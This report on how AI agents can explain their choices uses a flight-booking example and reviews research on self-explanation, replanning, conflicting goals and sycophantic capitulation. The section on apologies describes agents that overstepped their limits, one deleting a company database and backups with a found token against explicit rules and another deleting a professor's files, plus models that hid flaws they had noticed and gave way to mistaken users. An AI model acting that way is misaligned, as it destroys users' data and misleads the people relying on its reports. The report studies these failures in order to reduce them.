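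Karvonen and colleagues expect many of the written explanations to be partly wrong, so they use only the measured rates to evaluate other methods. From each investigation they take up to four claims that a particular edit would change the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They count a claim as true if the measured change was 50 points or more and as false if it was 15 or less, and they leave out claims in between. They also remove edits that changed several things at once or had effects that did not recur.

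An investigation costs about $1 to $2 in fees for the investigator and the judge, plus the cost of running the model under study. That seems reasonable for a fault that affects many users, but it is a lot to spend every time a user casually asks "Why?"

### What CHIVE found about other kinds of explanation

The researchers used thousands of these claims to test whether other sources of explanation help predict what a model will do. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and estimated the probability that a claim about it was true. Its score was the chance that it would give a true claim a higher probability than a false one, so guessing would score 0.5. For Gemma, it scored 0.814 from the conversation alone.

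Three tools that read a model's internal activity did not improve on this, and Opus scored between 0.808 and 0.812 with them. One tool answers questions about the activity, another describes it in words, and the third lists the concepts that seem to be active. All three helped in earlier studies to uncover quirks that researchers had trained into models. Here, their output often mentioned both the cause and the behaviour but almost never connected them. The written descriptions stated the connection for only 0.6 per cent of the claims where the edit had changed the behaviour.

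The models' own explanations did not help either. The researchers asked two untrained Qwen models why they had behaved as they did, then gave the answers to five other models. None of the five predicted the effects of edits better with those answers than from the conversation alone.

The researchers changed this for only one kind of answer, by training the two Qwen models to say yes or no when asked whether a given edit would change their behaviour. Both improved on new investigations, on conversations from a different source, and on questions with planted hints, which had not been part of the training. On the new investigations they roughly matched Opus 4.8, a much stronger model than the smaller Qwen. The larger Qwen still said yes too rarely. When a user's stated opinion had changed its verdict, it correctly said yes in 11 per cent of cases, up from none.

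Training the models to explain themselves in their own words made the larger Qwen better at saying whether a hint had influenced it (accuracy rose from 59 to 68 per cent), but not the smaller one. On the new investigations, the trained models' explanations were specific and confident but often wrong, so they helped weak models to predict behaviour but misled strong ones. A user who can read the conversation may be better off without such an explanation.

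Karvonen and colleagues also looked for privileged access. Like Binder and colleagues, they trained one model to predict its own behavior and another to predict the first model's behavior from the same records. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B each took both roles, and neither predicted itself better than the other model predicted it. Another team had found privileged access in the same two models using planted hints, so the question remains open.

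A builder who can run the test has little reason to ask the agent to predict the result. Prediction would be more useful where no clean edit exists. For example, it is hard to remove a model's suspicion that someone is testing it without changing anything else. CHIVE can't show how well any method works in such cases. It also studied mostly short chat answers, while an agent may take dozens of steps.

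### When re-running is unsafe or impossible

If the tester runs the flight agent 60 times on the real website, the agent could buy 60 tickets. Agents that send emails or delete files pose the same problem. The website may also have changed since the booking. If C has sold out or A costs more, the tester is studying a different choice. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) points out that a text log can't restore hidden state or an outside service that has changed, and that an exact comparison requires a snapshot of the environment. Repeating an hours-long coding job 60 times may also cost more than the answer is worth.

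A tester can check a single decision more quickly by using the log, which holds the exact text that the model received before it chose A. The tester restores that text, moves C to the top, lets the model choose, and blocks the booking. Each run takes a few seconds of computation and doesn't touch the website. But this only works up to the choice. If the agent reacts to the new list by opening a page that isn't in the log, the tester can't show it that page.

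A simulated environment can supply the missing pages. Canale and Soulis built a retailer's back office in which agents issue refunds, cancel orders and send emails without affecting anyone. Before each test, the software repeats the agent's earlier actions and checks that every response matches the original. Allouah and colleagues built a mock shop that can show products in any order and at any price. A similar booking site could run all the tests in the flight table, including those where the agent opens several pages before choosing.

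A simulation can't test the effect of anything its builders left out. The mock shop, for instance, has no separate product pages, so it can't show whether an agent would change its mind after reading one. An agent might also behave differently if it notices that the site is fake. A tester can check for these problems by first running the original situation in the simulator. If the agent chooses A much less often there than it does with the recorded text, the simulator is missing something that affects the choice. If the harness kept neither the search results nor the prompt, the tester can't restore the original situation, and the agent should answer that the cause is unknown.

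## Answering "Is there a better way?"

A user who learns that the flight agent took the first suitable flight will probably want to know whether it could have done better. To answer, the agent needs a standard for "better", and it must search for alternatives and compare them with the flight it chose. A mistake in any of these steps can lead it to wrongly answer "no". It may have judged by arrival time when the user cares about price, looked at only three flights, or compared the fares but forgotten the baggage fees.

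The user's noon deadline and €250 limit determine which flights are acceptable, but they are easy to mistake for a standard of which is better. Flights A and C are both acceptable. C is €35 cheaper and A lands 15 minutes earlier, so the better flight depends on a preference the user never mentioned. Most people would choose the cheaper flight, so the agent can reasonably judge by price if it tells the user that it is doing so. The same problem arises with automated planners. The one that Krarup and colleagues used ranks plans by total duration unless someone gives it another measure, and they note that plans often disappoint people who would have judged them differently.

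### Better then and better now

"Is there a better way?" can be about the choice the agent made or the choice the user has now. Suppose the airline charges €40 to cancel flight A. When the agent made the booking, C was in its search results at €205, so choosing C would have saved €35. If the user switches now, the airline refunds €200 of the €240 fare, and C costs €205. Switching therefore costs €5 more than keeping A. In general, it saves money only if

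fare paid for A − current fare for C > cancellation fee,

and here €35 is less than €40. The answers change with the fares and the fee:

| C's fare at booking | C's fare now | Cancellation fee | Was C better then? | Is C better now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €205 | €205 | €40 | Yes, by €35 | No, switching costs €5 |
| €205 | €205 | None | Yes, by €35 | Yes, by €35 |
| €260 | €205 | None | No, it was over the limit | Yes, by €35 |

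In the first case, the agent made a mistake that the user will want to prevent next time, but the user should keep the booking. In the last case, the agent did nothing wrong, but the user should switch. An agent that gives only one answer can mislead the user. In the first case, "No, keep A" is good advice but hides the mistake, while "Yes, C is cheaper" could lead the user to switch and lose €5.

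It isn't always obvious what the agent knew at the time. C was among the 12 flights in the model's prompt, so the agent had the information even if it didn't use it. If C had been on a second page of results that the agent never opened, the agent would not have known about it, but the user could still object that opening the page takes a few seconds. In that case, the agent can report that it did not open the second page and let the user judge whether it should have.

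### Planning again with the user's suggestion

People who ask whether there is a better way often have one in mind. Krarup and colleagues built a system that tries it out:

1. The user makes a suggestion, for example that a particular robot should deliver a particular pallet.
2. The software turns the suggestion into a constraint φ and adds it to the original planning problem Π. Any plan that solves the new problem, written Π × φ, also solves Π.
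3. The same planner solves the new problem.
4. A separate program checks the new plan against the original problem.
5. The user sees both plans side by side with their costs. Colours mark the actions that the planner added, removed or rescheduled.
6. The user accepts one of the plans or makes another suggestion.

The second step requires no change to the planner. To force an action into the plan, the software creates a fact that only this action can make true, such as "Tom has loaded pallet 2", and adds it to the goal. To forbid an action, the software creates a fact that is true at the start and would be made false by the action, then requires that fact to be true at the end.

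Cashmore and colleagues, who built an earlier version of the system, tried this on the warehouse plan in which Tom drives away from a waiting pallet. The original plan takes 20.0 minutes, and the other robot, Jerry, delivers both pallets. The user suggests that Tom pick up the pallet. In the new plan, which takes 23.5 minutes, Tom picks it up, puts it straight back on the same shelf, and leaves it for Jerry. The user then asks whether Tom should have taken the pallet to its destination. With that as the constraint, the planner finds a plan that takes 21.5 minutes. The user can now compare a sensible version of their idea with the original plan, which is a minute and a half faster.

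The plan in which Tom puts the pallet back follows the user's suggestion without really trying it. Krarup and colleagues developed a stricter constraint that requires the suggested action to contribute to a goal. They tested it with the suggestion that Tom prepare shelf 4, which neither delivery needs. With the ordinary constraint, Tom prepares the shelf and nobody uses it. With the stricter one, he carries a pallet to shelf 4, puts it down, picks it up again and drives on, and the plan takes 29.0 minutes. The preparation now contributes to the delivery, but only because Tom makes a pointless stop. Similarly, a language-model agent asked to try another booking site might open the site, ignore the results and report that A is still the best choice.

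### What a better or worse result shows

Adding a constraint can rule plans out but can't create new ones. If M(π) is the cost of a plan π, then

min M(π) over plans for Π × φ ≥ min M(π) over plans for Π.

So if the planner finds a better plan after the user adds a constraint, its first search must have missed it. This happened quite often when Krarup and colleagues tested their method on randomly generated suggestions, particularly for harder problems. In the most extreme case, the new plan was about a third shorter than the original. The suggestions sometimes led the planner to good plans it had missed because they left it with less to search, not because they targeted any weakness in the original plans.

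A worse result is harder to interpret, because either the suggestion is worse or the planner failed to find the best way to carry it out, as happened when Tom put the pallet back. The user should therefore consider refining the suggestion before giving up on it.

The tests also measured how much longer users would have to wait, and the median extra planning time was under 4 seconds for each of the 12 problems. The planner failed to solve 86 of the 840 constrained problems in the time allowed, which was three minutes for most of them. In a second test, the researchers added up to 12 constraints, one at a time, to each of 30 problems. With five minutes per attempt, the planner still solved 20 of the problems with all 12 constraints. The planner is fast enough for a conversation about problems of this size, though an agent that has to query live websites would be slower.

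Krarup and colleagues then asked 20 volunteers to use the system on the warehouse plan. All could make suggestions and see the resulting plans, but only half saw the costs and differences highlighted. The median rating for satisfaction with the explanations, on a five-point scale, was 4 with highlighting and 3 without. People with highlighting also asked more questions (5.1 on average, versus 3.7).

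Both groups could replan, so the study shows the value of highlighting the comparison, not of replanning itself. The groups were small, and the reported p-value (about 0.0000001) seems to come from treating each person's several ratings as independent. The researchers also did not measure whether anyone ended up with a better plan. Several participants wanted something the system doesn't provide, which one described as "the logic behind the reason that a specific action has been decided". Comparing two plans shows what the user's suggestion would change, but not what caused the planner to choose the first one.

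### When the planner finds nothing

In the 86 failures, the planner ran out of time without proving that the problems had no solution, so the system would have had no basis for telling a user that their suggestion was impossible. Any system that answers questions about alternatives can face this problem.

*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025) addresses this problem in the harder setting of hybrid systems, which combine separate actions, such as opening a valve, with quantities that change continuously, such as the water level in a tank. Sarwar's method also turns the user's question into a constraint and plans again. It handles some further questions, including whether a shorter plan exists. To find the best alternative, the tool replans repeatedly, tightening the limit when the planner succeeds and relaxing it when the planner fails.

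No algorithm can decide for every hybrid system whether a plan exists. When a planner fails, the user can't tell whether the task is impossible or the planner just couldn't solve it. Sarwar adds a separate check, bounded reachability analysis, which tries to prove that the system cannot reach the goal within a set bound. If the proof succeeds, the software can report that no plan exists within that bound, rather than only that the planner didn't find one.

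A user who learns that a task is impossible will usually want to know why. For some of these tasks, Sarwar's software looks for a smallest group of constraints that cannot all hold together. The same idea can be used to look for a smallest group of the user's goals that cannot all be achieved together.

### Which goals conflict

Fouilhé and colleagues use two kinds of sets to explain why a user's goals conflict and which goals the user could give up to resolve the conflict. A minimal unsolvable subset is a set of goals that no plan can achieve together, although a plan could achieve the rest if the user gave up any one of them. A minimal correction set is a set of goals that the user could give up to make all the others achievable together, with no goal given up unnecessarily.

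In their example, a parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a sports match. Cooking and the match both happen in the evening, so the parent can't do both, but either one fits with shopping. The only minimal unsolvable subset is

{cooking, match}.

The full list of three goals is also impossible, but it is not minimal because it would still be impossible without shopping. The two minimal correction sets are {cooking} and {match}, since giving up either activity makes the other two goals possible. Giving up both would also work, but it isn't necessary.

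A correction has to resolve every conflict. Suppose shopping also clashed with the match. The parent could then either give up the match or keep it and give up both cooking and shopping.

If the current plan includes the match, the parent might ask "Why can't I cook dinner?" The system looks for conflicts between cooking and the goals that the plan already achieves, and answers that cooking conflicts with the match. If the parent asks "How can I find time to cook dinner?", the system answers that they would have to cancel the match. It doesn't work out whether that would be better. Fouilhé and colleagues suppose that the match is worth 3 points to the parent, cooking 2 and shopping 1. The match with shopping is then worth 4 points and cooking with shopping only 3, so the parent should keep the match. The planner doesn't have these values, so the parent has to make the comparison.

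The flight user who wants to pay less than €200 has the same kind of conflict. Among the 12 flights, the cheapest that lands before noon costs €205, so {before noon, under €200} is a minimal unsolvable subset. The user can give up the deadline and take B, or give up the €200 limit and take C. Presenting these options is more useful than saying "No such flight is available", because the user learns what they would have to give up for each flight.

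### Conversation or templates

In the family-afternoon study by Fouilhé and colleagues, participants chose from 19 goals, each worth a known number of points. They had 15 minutes and could earn a bonus for a high score. There were 224 minimal conflicts and 313 minimal corrections, too many to read through, so participants had to find the relevant ones by asking questions. Sixty-five participants chose questions from a menu and received templated answers. The other 66 could ask freely through a language model.

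| | Free conversation | Templates |
|---|---|---|
| Average best score (maximum 27) | 20.8 | 20.5 |
| People who reached the maximum | 10 of 66 | 9 of 65 |
| Average number of questions | 11.4 | 22.8 |

The scores were almost the same, but people in the conversation group asked half as many questions and rated the explanations more helpful for improving their plans. They could ask fewer questions because one typed question could cover several goals. On average, they asked 11.4 questions, which led to 41.7 queries to the planning software.

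Even in the conversation group, most questions came from the system's suggestions, which the researchers had added after people in a pilot study struggled to think of questions. One popular suggestion was to ask whether the plan could meet any other goals while keeping the current ones. This is a precise version of "Is there a better way?", because adding a goal without dropping one improves the plan. A flight agent could similarly suggest asking, "Is there a cheaper flight that still lands before noon?"

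The equal scores make it hard to argue that free conversation led to better plans, even though people found it more helpful. Within the conversation group, people who asked more questions tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.33), but people who tried harder may have both asked more and scored higher. The study had no group without explanations, so we can't tell how much the conflict answers helped, though the researchers cite an earlier experiment in which such answers did better than none. They computed all the conflicts in advance to keep the system responsive, but an agent whose user keeps changing the goals would have to compute them as it goes. They also did not check whether the language model summarised the conflicts correctly for the user.

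### Whether language models improve their own plans

Most language-model agents have no formal planner, so a user who asks one for a better way is usually asking the same model that made the first choice to improve on it. The evidence on whether this works is mixed. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of self-improving agents, reports that models that try to correct themselves unaided can fail or make the result worse, but that revisions improve when something reliably identifies the errors. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another survey, reports that self-correction works less well when the critic has the same blind spots as the model that wrote the answer, and that self-criticism can't supply information the model lacks. If C had been on an unopened page of results, the flight agent could not have found it by thinking harder about the first page.

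The best results come from a Google DeepMind study by Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*. Models planned how to rearrange a few stacked blocks, then checked each action in the plan by deciding whether the rules allowed it and working out where the blocks would be afterwards. If a model found a mistake, it wrote a new plan with the failed plan and its criticism in the prompt. No outside program told it whether it was right. Gemini 1.5 Pro's success rate rose from 49.8 to 89.3 per cent, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 68 to 89.5 per cent. A smaller model, Gemma 2 27B, did not improve on this task.

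The critique probably worked so well because the rules were explicit and the model had to apply them at every step. "Is there a better way?" gives a model much less to check. Bohnet and colleagues also counted any plan that reached the goal as correct, so the results do not show whether models can find a better plan when the first one already works.

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) found much less benefit in four older models, including GPT-4o. The tasks included moving packages and assigning hospital beds, and a formal checker hidden from the models tested every action. Letting a model critique and revise its plan never raised its success rate by more than five percentage points, but the critique covered only errors such as unknown names and bad formatting. In a separate test, using a second call to the same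 model to review each action before the agent took it didn't help either, perhaps because the reviewer had the same history as the agent and couldn't look anything up. Many of the plans that models wrote in advance didn't work, but 83 per cent of the successful ones were as short as possible, which is more encouraging for users who want a better plan.

*Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Asking models to refine their work helped a lot with complete plans but less with decisions about the next step or two, where a model could change a decision that was already right. Choosing a flight is closer to a single decision than to a complete plan. If an agent treats "Is there a better way?" as a hint that its choice was wrong, it may replace a good flight with a worse one.

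### Searching without a planner

These results suggest that an agent should have its model or the booking site produce alternatives, and have ordinary software check and compare them where it can, rather than just ask the model to reconsider.

The agent should look for alternatives without starting from its first choice. If the prompt says that the agent booked A and gives a reason for it, the model may just justify A. A builder can avoid this by sending the user's request to a fresh copy of the model without mentioning the booking. But the copy has the same tendencies, and in the invented test of list order, the agent nearly always chose A from the original list, so a copy given that list would probably choose A again. The agent could forbid A, as Krarup's system would, but a model that takes the first suitable flight might then choose the next one on the list and still miss C. It is safer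 to ask for every flight that meets both conditions, or to sort the results by price first.

Next, the agent has to check each alternative against the user's conditions, because models often break them. In the tests by Sun and colleagues, a language model judged that 16 per cent of GPT-5's complete plans and 24 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's violated an instruction or a constraint. Newer models may do better, but a few lines of code can check a fare and an arrival time without this risk. Code can't check a condition like "not too early", so the agent may have to ask the user what it means. The agent should also look up the current fare and cancellation fee, since the log only has those from the time of booking.

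The agent can then compare the remaining options by the standard it told the user about. If no option is best on everything the user cares about, the agent should describe the trade-off and let the user decide.

### "None found" and "none exists"

A search that finds nothing better supports only a limited claim. Suppose the agent had booked C and the user asked whether there was anything cheaper. The agent's answer should reflect where it looked:

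| Search | What the agent can say |
|---|---|
| Software compared all 12 results | "C is the cheapest of these 12 flights that lands before noon." |
| The agent also searched two other sites | "I found nothing cheaper on two other sites." |
| Nobody checked nearby airports | "I did not check nearby airports." |

The first answer can be definite because the list is short enough to check in full. None of these searches would justify saying "There is no cheaper flight."

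In tests with impossible tasks, models have mostly made the opposite mistake and produced a plan anyway. The models that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested recognised that a task was impossible in only 32 of 360 attempts (8.9 per cent), but wrongly called a solvable task impossible just once in 1,440. The newer models that Sun and colleagues tested did better, though how much better depended on why the task was impossible. GPT-5 refused 80 per cent of tasks with contradictory requirements but only 40 per cent of those with missing information, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 72 and 19 per cent. A user who asks for a better way may therefore be more likely to get an alternative that doesn't work than a false claim that none exists. Checking alternatives against the user's conditions catches many that don't work. If the check rejects them all, the agent should still say "none found", because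 it may have missed a good option.

For the user who has already booked A and would pay €40 to cancel, a good answer would be: "Yes, C would have been better when I booked. It also lands before noon and cost €35 less. Switching now would cost you €5 more than keeping A, because of the €40 cancellation fee. I compared only the 12 flights on this site."

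## Keeping the agent from giving way when it is questioned

Suppose the flight agent had booked C, the cheapest of the 12 flights that lands before noon, and the user asked "Is there a better way?" out of curiosity. An agent that reads the question as disapproval may apologise and rebook, leaving the user with a worse flight. This is capitulation, which means giving up a correct answer or sound choice because the user questioned it, without new evidence. The opposite error is to defend a bad choice, as an agent that had booked A would do if it insisted that A met both conditions and never mentioned C.

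A builder has to measure both how often the agent abandons a correct decision and how often it defends a wrong one, because reducing one error can easily increase the other. For example, an agent that never gives way will also never correct its mistakes.

### How often models give way

*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (Jittham, August 2026) reports an experiment with six models and 200 hotel reviews, half genuine and half invented. The models judged whether each review was genuine, and then a scripted user replied. The models changed 4 to 11 per cent of their answers when the user said "Are you sure? Please reconsider your answer", and 15.5 to 34 per cent when the user called the answer wrong and asserted the opposite. Jittham suggests that models take a request to reconsider as a sign that they made a mistake, but did not test this.

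Some of these changes were corrections. The user contradicted every answer, and so was right whenever the model had misjudged a review, which happened about 40 per cent of the time. But the models abandoned a correct answer in 19.4 per cent of trials and corrected a wrong one in only 6.1 per cent. By those figures, accuracy should have fallen by about 13 points, yet the paper reports a fall of about 6, so it is unclear how much harm the pressure did. The models were also fairly old and had no tools, and people do only slightly better than chance at this task. An agent that can look up a fare has better grounds for keeping its answer.

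The wording of the challenge can also distort the results. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) found this problem in SycEval, a benchmark for sycophancy (the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy). SycEval had reported that models give way more often when the user objects before they answer than after. But among its milder objections, only the early ones named the answer the user wanted. Gupta and colleagues added late objections that also named an answer. Naming an answer made models follow the user more often, by 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points depending on the test. When both early and late objections named one, the effect of timing reversed in three of five tests.

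The second problem was the instruction on how to format the reply. When the researchers moved it from the objection to the original question, capitulation on the same 36 questions rose by 19 points in one small model and fell by 7.8 points in another. They also reworded the instruction slightly, so its position may not explain the whole difference.

Jittham's comparison has a similar weakness, because the stronger challenge both expressed disagreement and named an answer. A capitulation rate measures how a model responds to a particular script, so a builder who wants to know how often a flight agent gives way should test it with questions its users ask.

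### Whether an empty challenge does any good

An empty challenge, such as "Are you sure?", gives the model no new information. Two studies from late 2026 disagree about whether it helps. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) finds that empty challenges make models abandon correct answers and correct almost no wrong ones. *Room to Reconsider* (Ook Lee, 2026) finds that they can raise accuracy if the model has room to reason before it settles on an answer.

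| | Tran | Ook Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Short factual questions without options | Multiple choice, four options |
| Follow-up | Mainly requests to answer again, briefly | "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" |
| Length of reply | Brief | Up to 96 or 1,024 tokens (word fragments) |
| Wrong answers tested | 81 that had survived one repeat of the question | All wrong first answers |
| Wrong answers repaired | 2 of 81 after further repeats | 12% with short replies, 43% with long ones |

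The table gives Tran's results for Qwen2.5-7B and Lee's for Qwen3-4B. When Tran's user supplied the correct answer, the model corrected 75 to 95 per cent of the same 81 errors.

In Lee's experiment, longer replies also made Qwen3-4B abandon more correct answers (13.6 per cent, up from 8.4), but the repairs outweighed this, and accuracy rose by 5.7 points. If a is the model's accuracy before the challenge, c the share of wrong answers it corrects and k the share of correct answers it abandons, the change in accuracy is

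Δ = (1 − a)c − ak.

A challenge therefore helps only if the agent's initial accuracy, a, is below c/(c + k), which is 76 per cent for these rates. An agent with the same rates that was right 90 per cent of the time would lose almost 8 percentage points, because it would have far more correct answers to abandon than errors to correct. But the rates vary with the task. On an easier set of questions, Qwen3-4B abandoned only 3.6 per cent of its correct answers, and the challenge helped even though the model's initial accuracy was 86 per cent.

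The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the disagreement. More reasoning can help a model work out an answer, but it can't supply a fact that the model never learned. Lee's models could also see the correct answer among the options. Guessing among the other three would have repaired at most a third of the errors, so it alone can't explain the 43 per cent. But the options may have made reasoning easier. Tran's 81 errors were harder to repair than average because they had already remained after the question was repeated once.

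An experiment combining the two designs could settle this. The same models would answer factual questions and questions they could work out, with and without options, in short and long replies, and the researchers would count every error. If the models corrected factual errors in long replies even without options, room to reason would be the main explanation. If long replies helped only with questions the models could work out, each study's conclusion would hold for the questions it used.

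The second result seems more likely. When Tran gave models a sentence from a search, they corrected 67 to 76 per cent of their persistent errors if the sentence contained the answer and at most 16 per cent if it did not. The flight agent can answer "Are you sure C is the cheapest?" from the 12 results, but if the user is asking about other sites, the agent has to search them.

Letting a model reason before it replies also doesn't stop it from giving way to a user who confidently asserts a wrong answer. Under Jittham's stronger challenge, the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek R1 changed 24.5 and 26 per cent of their answers, respectively.

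### When the user suggests something worse

Users also make bad suggestions before the agent has chosen anything. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a plausible but misleading suggestion to tasks from six existing benchmarks. In some airline tasks, for example, the user claims to remember that upgrading to business class will solve the problem. Nearly every score fell across the five models tested. The largest relative drop was 46.7 per cent, when Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate on command-line tasks fell from 67.4 to 36.0 per cent.

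On the airline tasks, the scores of three Gemini models fell by about half, even though the simulated user had instructions to back down if the agent objected. A user who kept insisting made little further difference on these tasks. When the researchers told the agents to expect insistence and defend their reasoning, the drops shrank to 16 to 29 per cent.

In their written reasoning on the customer-service tasks, including the airline ones, the Gemini models recognised the flaw in about 92 per cent of runs, but in 23 to 34 per cent of those runs they never told the user. More evidence would not have helped in these cases. A builder could use software to compare the reasoning with the reply and flag any objection the agent left out.

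It also helps if the agent can check its results. When Wu and colleagues ordered agents to follow the misleading suggestions on one set of coding tasks, the agents still solved 50 to 61 per cent of them, because they could run tests and correct themselves.

### Apologies after a failure

An agent can give way by apologizing, since agreeing with an upset user is easy. One of Lee's models, OLMo-2 7B, opened 80 per cent of its long replies with a concession such as "You're right" or "I apologize". Yet 59 per cent of its first answers had been correct, and it abandoned only about a fifth of those correct answers. It often conceded a mistake it had not made and then kept its answer. An apology is therefore weak evidence that anything went wrong.

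When an agent has obviously caused damage, we still need to ask what else its apology establishes. In April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Mallett (2026) reports in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* that when the founder, Jer Crane, asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had acted on its own to "fix" a credential mismatch. Gizmodo's *Claude powered agent apparently deletes company database debases itself further in confession* quotes more of the reply, including "I guessed instead of verifying" and an admission that the agent had not read the relevant documentation from Railway, the cloud provider.

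The confession is useful as a list of things Crane could check in a log, such as whether anyone had asked for the deletion, what command the agent ran and whether it had opened Railway's documentation. "I guessed" is harder to confirm from a log. The agent had apparently received instructions such as "NEVER run destructive/irreversible git commands", and any model that saw those rules and a record of the deletion could have written much the same confession. Futurism's *Claude AI deletes company database* cautions that Crane's account relies heavily on the agent's self-diagnosis and so is "not wholly reliable".

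The apology also doesn't show that the agent alone was at fault. Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) reports that Crane blamed "systemic failures" in AI infrastructure. According to Futurism, the agent found an API token, a credential that lets software use a service, and used it to delete the database and its recent backups in a single request. A token without permission to delete would have prevented this whether or not the agent guessed. Someone who accepts "I guessed" as the whole explanation might only add another rule to the prompt, although the agent had already broken existing rules.

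An agent's remorse doesn't undo the damage either. One agent blamed its "own carelessness" after deleting files belonging to William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, who later recovered them through Dropbox, Tom's Hardware reports. After a deletion, a user most urgently needs a list of what is gone and where copies might survive. An explanation of the cause, based on the log, can follow. A builder can also test how much an agent's apologies mean by accusing it of a mistake it did not make.

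### Recording reasons and confidence before the complaint

The remedy with the best evidence is to have the agent write down what it has checked before it sees the user's reaction. Bui (2026), in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, takes the idea from Annie Duke, who advises people in her book *Thinking in Bets* (2018) to write down what they believe, why, and how sure they are before they see how a decision turns out. Research on hindsight shows that people who already know the outcome tend to reinterpret how strong the evidence looked beforehand. The agent lists its main claims, its confidence in each from 0 to 1, and the evidence. For flight C, the list might be:

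| Claim | Confidence | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| C is the cheapest of the 12 flights that lands before noon | 0.98 | Software compared all 12 |
| No other site has a cheaper suitable flight | 0.40 | None; not checked |

When the user objects, the agent looks for the claim the objection is about. If its confidence in that claim is at least 0.5 and the objection is vague, it keeps its work and asks what is wrong. If the objection is specific, it checks the claim. It fixes a weak claim when the user identifies a fault, and if the complaint could refer to several weak claims, it asks which one the user means.

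Bui tested this with five Gemini models and simulated users. In one test, each model started from 20 finished reports, 15 of them sound and 5 faulty, which gave 75 trials with sound reports and 25 with faulty ones. The user complained about the sound reports without good reason and gave valid corrections to the faulty ones:

| When the agent recorded its claims | Sound reports it spoiled | Faulty reports it fixed |
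|---|---|---|
| Never | 41 of 75 (54.7%) | 24 of 25 |
| After reading the complaint | 34 of 75 (45.3%) | 24 of 25 |
| Before reading the complaint | 9 of 75 (12.0%) | 23 of 25 |

Timing mattered most, because agents that had already read the complaint wrote records that agreed with it. The faulty reports show that the agents did not simply become stubborn, though there were only 25 such cases, drawn from five reports.

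In a test on reviewing code, the record reduced mistaken reversals from 12.2 to 0.02 per cent. This is less impressive than it looks, because the complaints never identified a fault, and the instructions were that a confident agent should change nothing unless a complaint did so. The method can also preserve errors. On some financial problems, smaller models recorded a wrong calculation and then stuck to it when the user offered a helpful hint. In long coding sessions, agents sometimes later recorded a mistaken complaint as a verified fact.

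### New evidence, neutral wording and a separate copy

A simpler approach is to tell the agent not to change its answer without new evidence. In Bui's tests, this rule prevented almost all mistaken reversals on multiple-choice questions. But when users reported real bugs in unfinished code, agents with stand-firm rules left the code unchanged 54 to 70 per cent of the time. In Lee's experiment, a similar instruction had no measurable effect on Qwen3-4B with short replies. The rule also depends on what the agent counts as evidence. In Tran's tests, a retrieved sentence that lacked the answer made models abandon up to 70 per cent of their correct answers. The flight agent should therefore change its recommendation only for evidence about the claim in dispute, such as a lower fare it can look up.

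Neutral wording should also help. Models changed far fewer answers after "Are you sure?" than after an explicit contradiction, and Gupta and colleagues found that naming an answer makes models more likely to give it. A user could ask "How do flights A and C compare on price and arrival time?" instead of "Shouldn't you have booked A?" The software could rewrite a pointed question this way before it reaches the model. The rewrite must keep any facts in the question, because a user who names a better flight may be right. The experiments varied what users wrote, so they do not show how well automatic rewriting would work.

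A third option is to answer in a separate copy of the conversation, much as OpenClaw does with side questions. Bui describes Self-Blinding, a method by Christian and Mazor in which a fresh copy of the model evaluates a decision before it sees context that might bias it. As in a search for alternatives, the copy would not see the earlier choice. It would also not see the complaint. This removes the pressure to give way but adds no information. In Tran's experiment, starting a fresh chat repaired none of the 81 persistent errors. A separate copy is therefore better suited to protecting a sound choice than to finding a flight the agent never saw.

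### A bad and a good reply

In the case where the agent has booked C and the user asks "Is there a better way?", a bad reply would be:

> "You're right, I'm sorry. I should have been more careful. Flight A lands earlier, so I've switched you to it."

The user had only asked a question and has now lost €75: €35 for the dearer flight and €40 for the cancellation. The apology also suggests a mistake that the agent never made. A good reply would be:

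> "Of the 12 flights on this site, C is the cheapest that lands before noon. A lands 15 minutes earlier but costs €35 more. I haven't checked other sites. Should I, or have you seen a better flight?"

If the user answers "I just feel you could do better", the agent has no reason to change the booking, but it can offer to search elsewhere. If the user has seen a suitable flight for €150 on another site, the agent should look it up, add the €40 cancellation fee, and offer to switch if the fare is real.

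## Teaching agents to give accurate accounts of their reasons

Logs, re-runs and claims recorded in advance all compensate for the risk that a model's own account is false. Developers could also train the model to give more accurate accounts. OpenAI and Anthropic already ask for accuracy in their written rules, and researchers have tried several ways to reward it.

### What developers ask for

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces the five values behind the current version, dated 29 October 2026. One is "Be honest and transparent", which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) paraphrases as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*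 (2026), under a new section on human oversight, models should make errors and risks visible.

Versions of the Spec from 2025 also applied the duty of honesty to explanations. A model's account of its decisions was meant to reflect what actually drove its behaviour, although the model could keep its hidden reasoning private. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an August 2026 update that added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should treat false premises. If a user asks the agent that booked flight A "Why did you go for the cheapest?", the agent should correct the false premise before giving any reason.

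One recent change goes in the opposite direction. The newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, notes that OpenAI moved the principle "Control and communicate side effects" from the root level, which users can't override, to the user level, which they can. A user could now tell an agent not to report side effects, though the change may make little practical difference.

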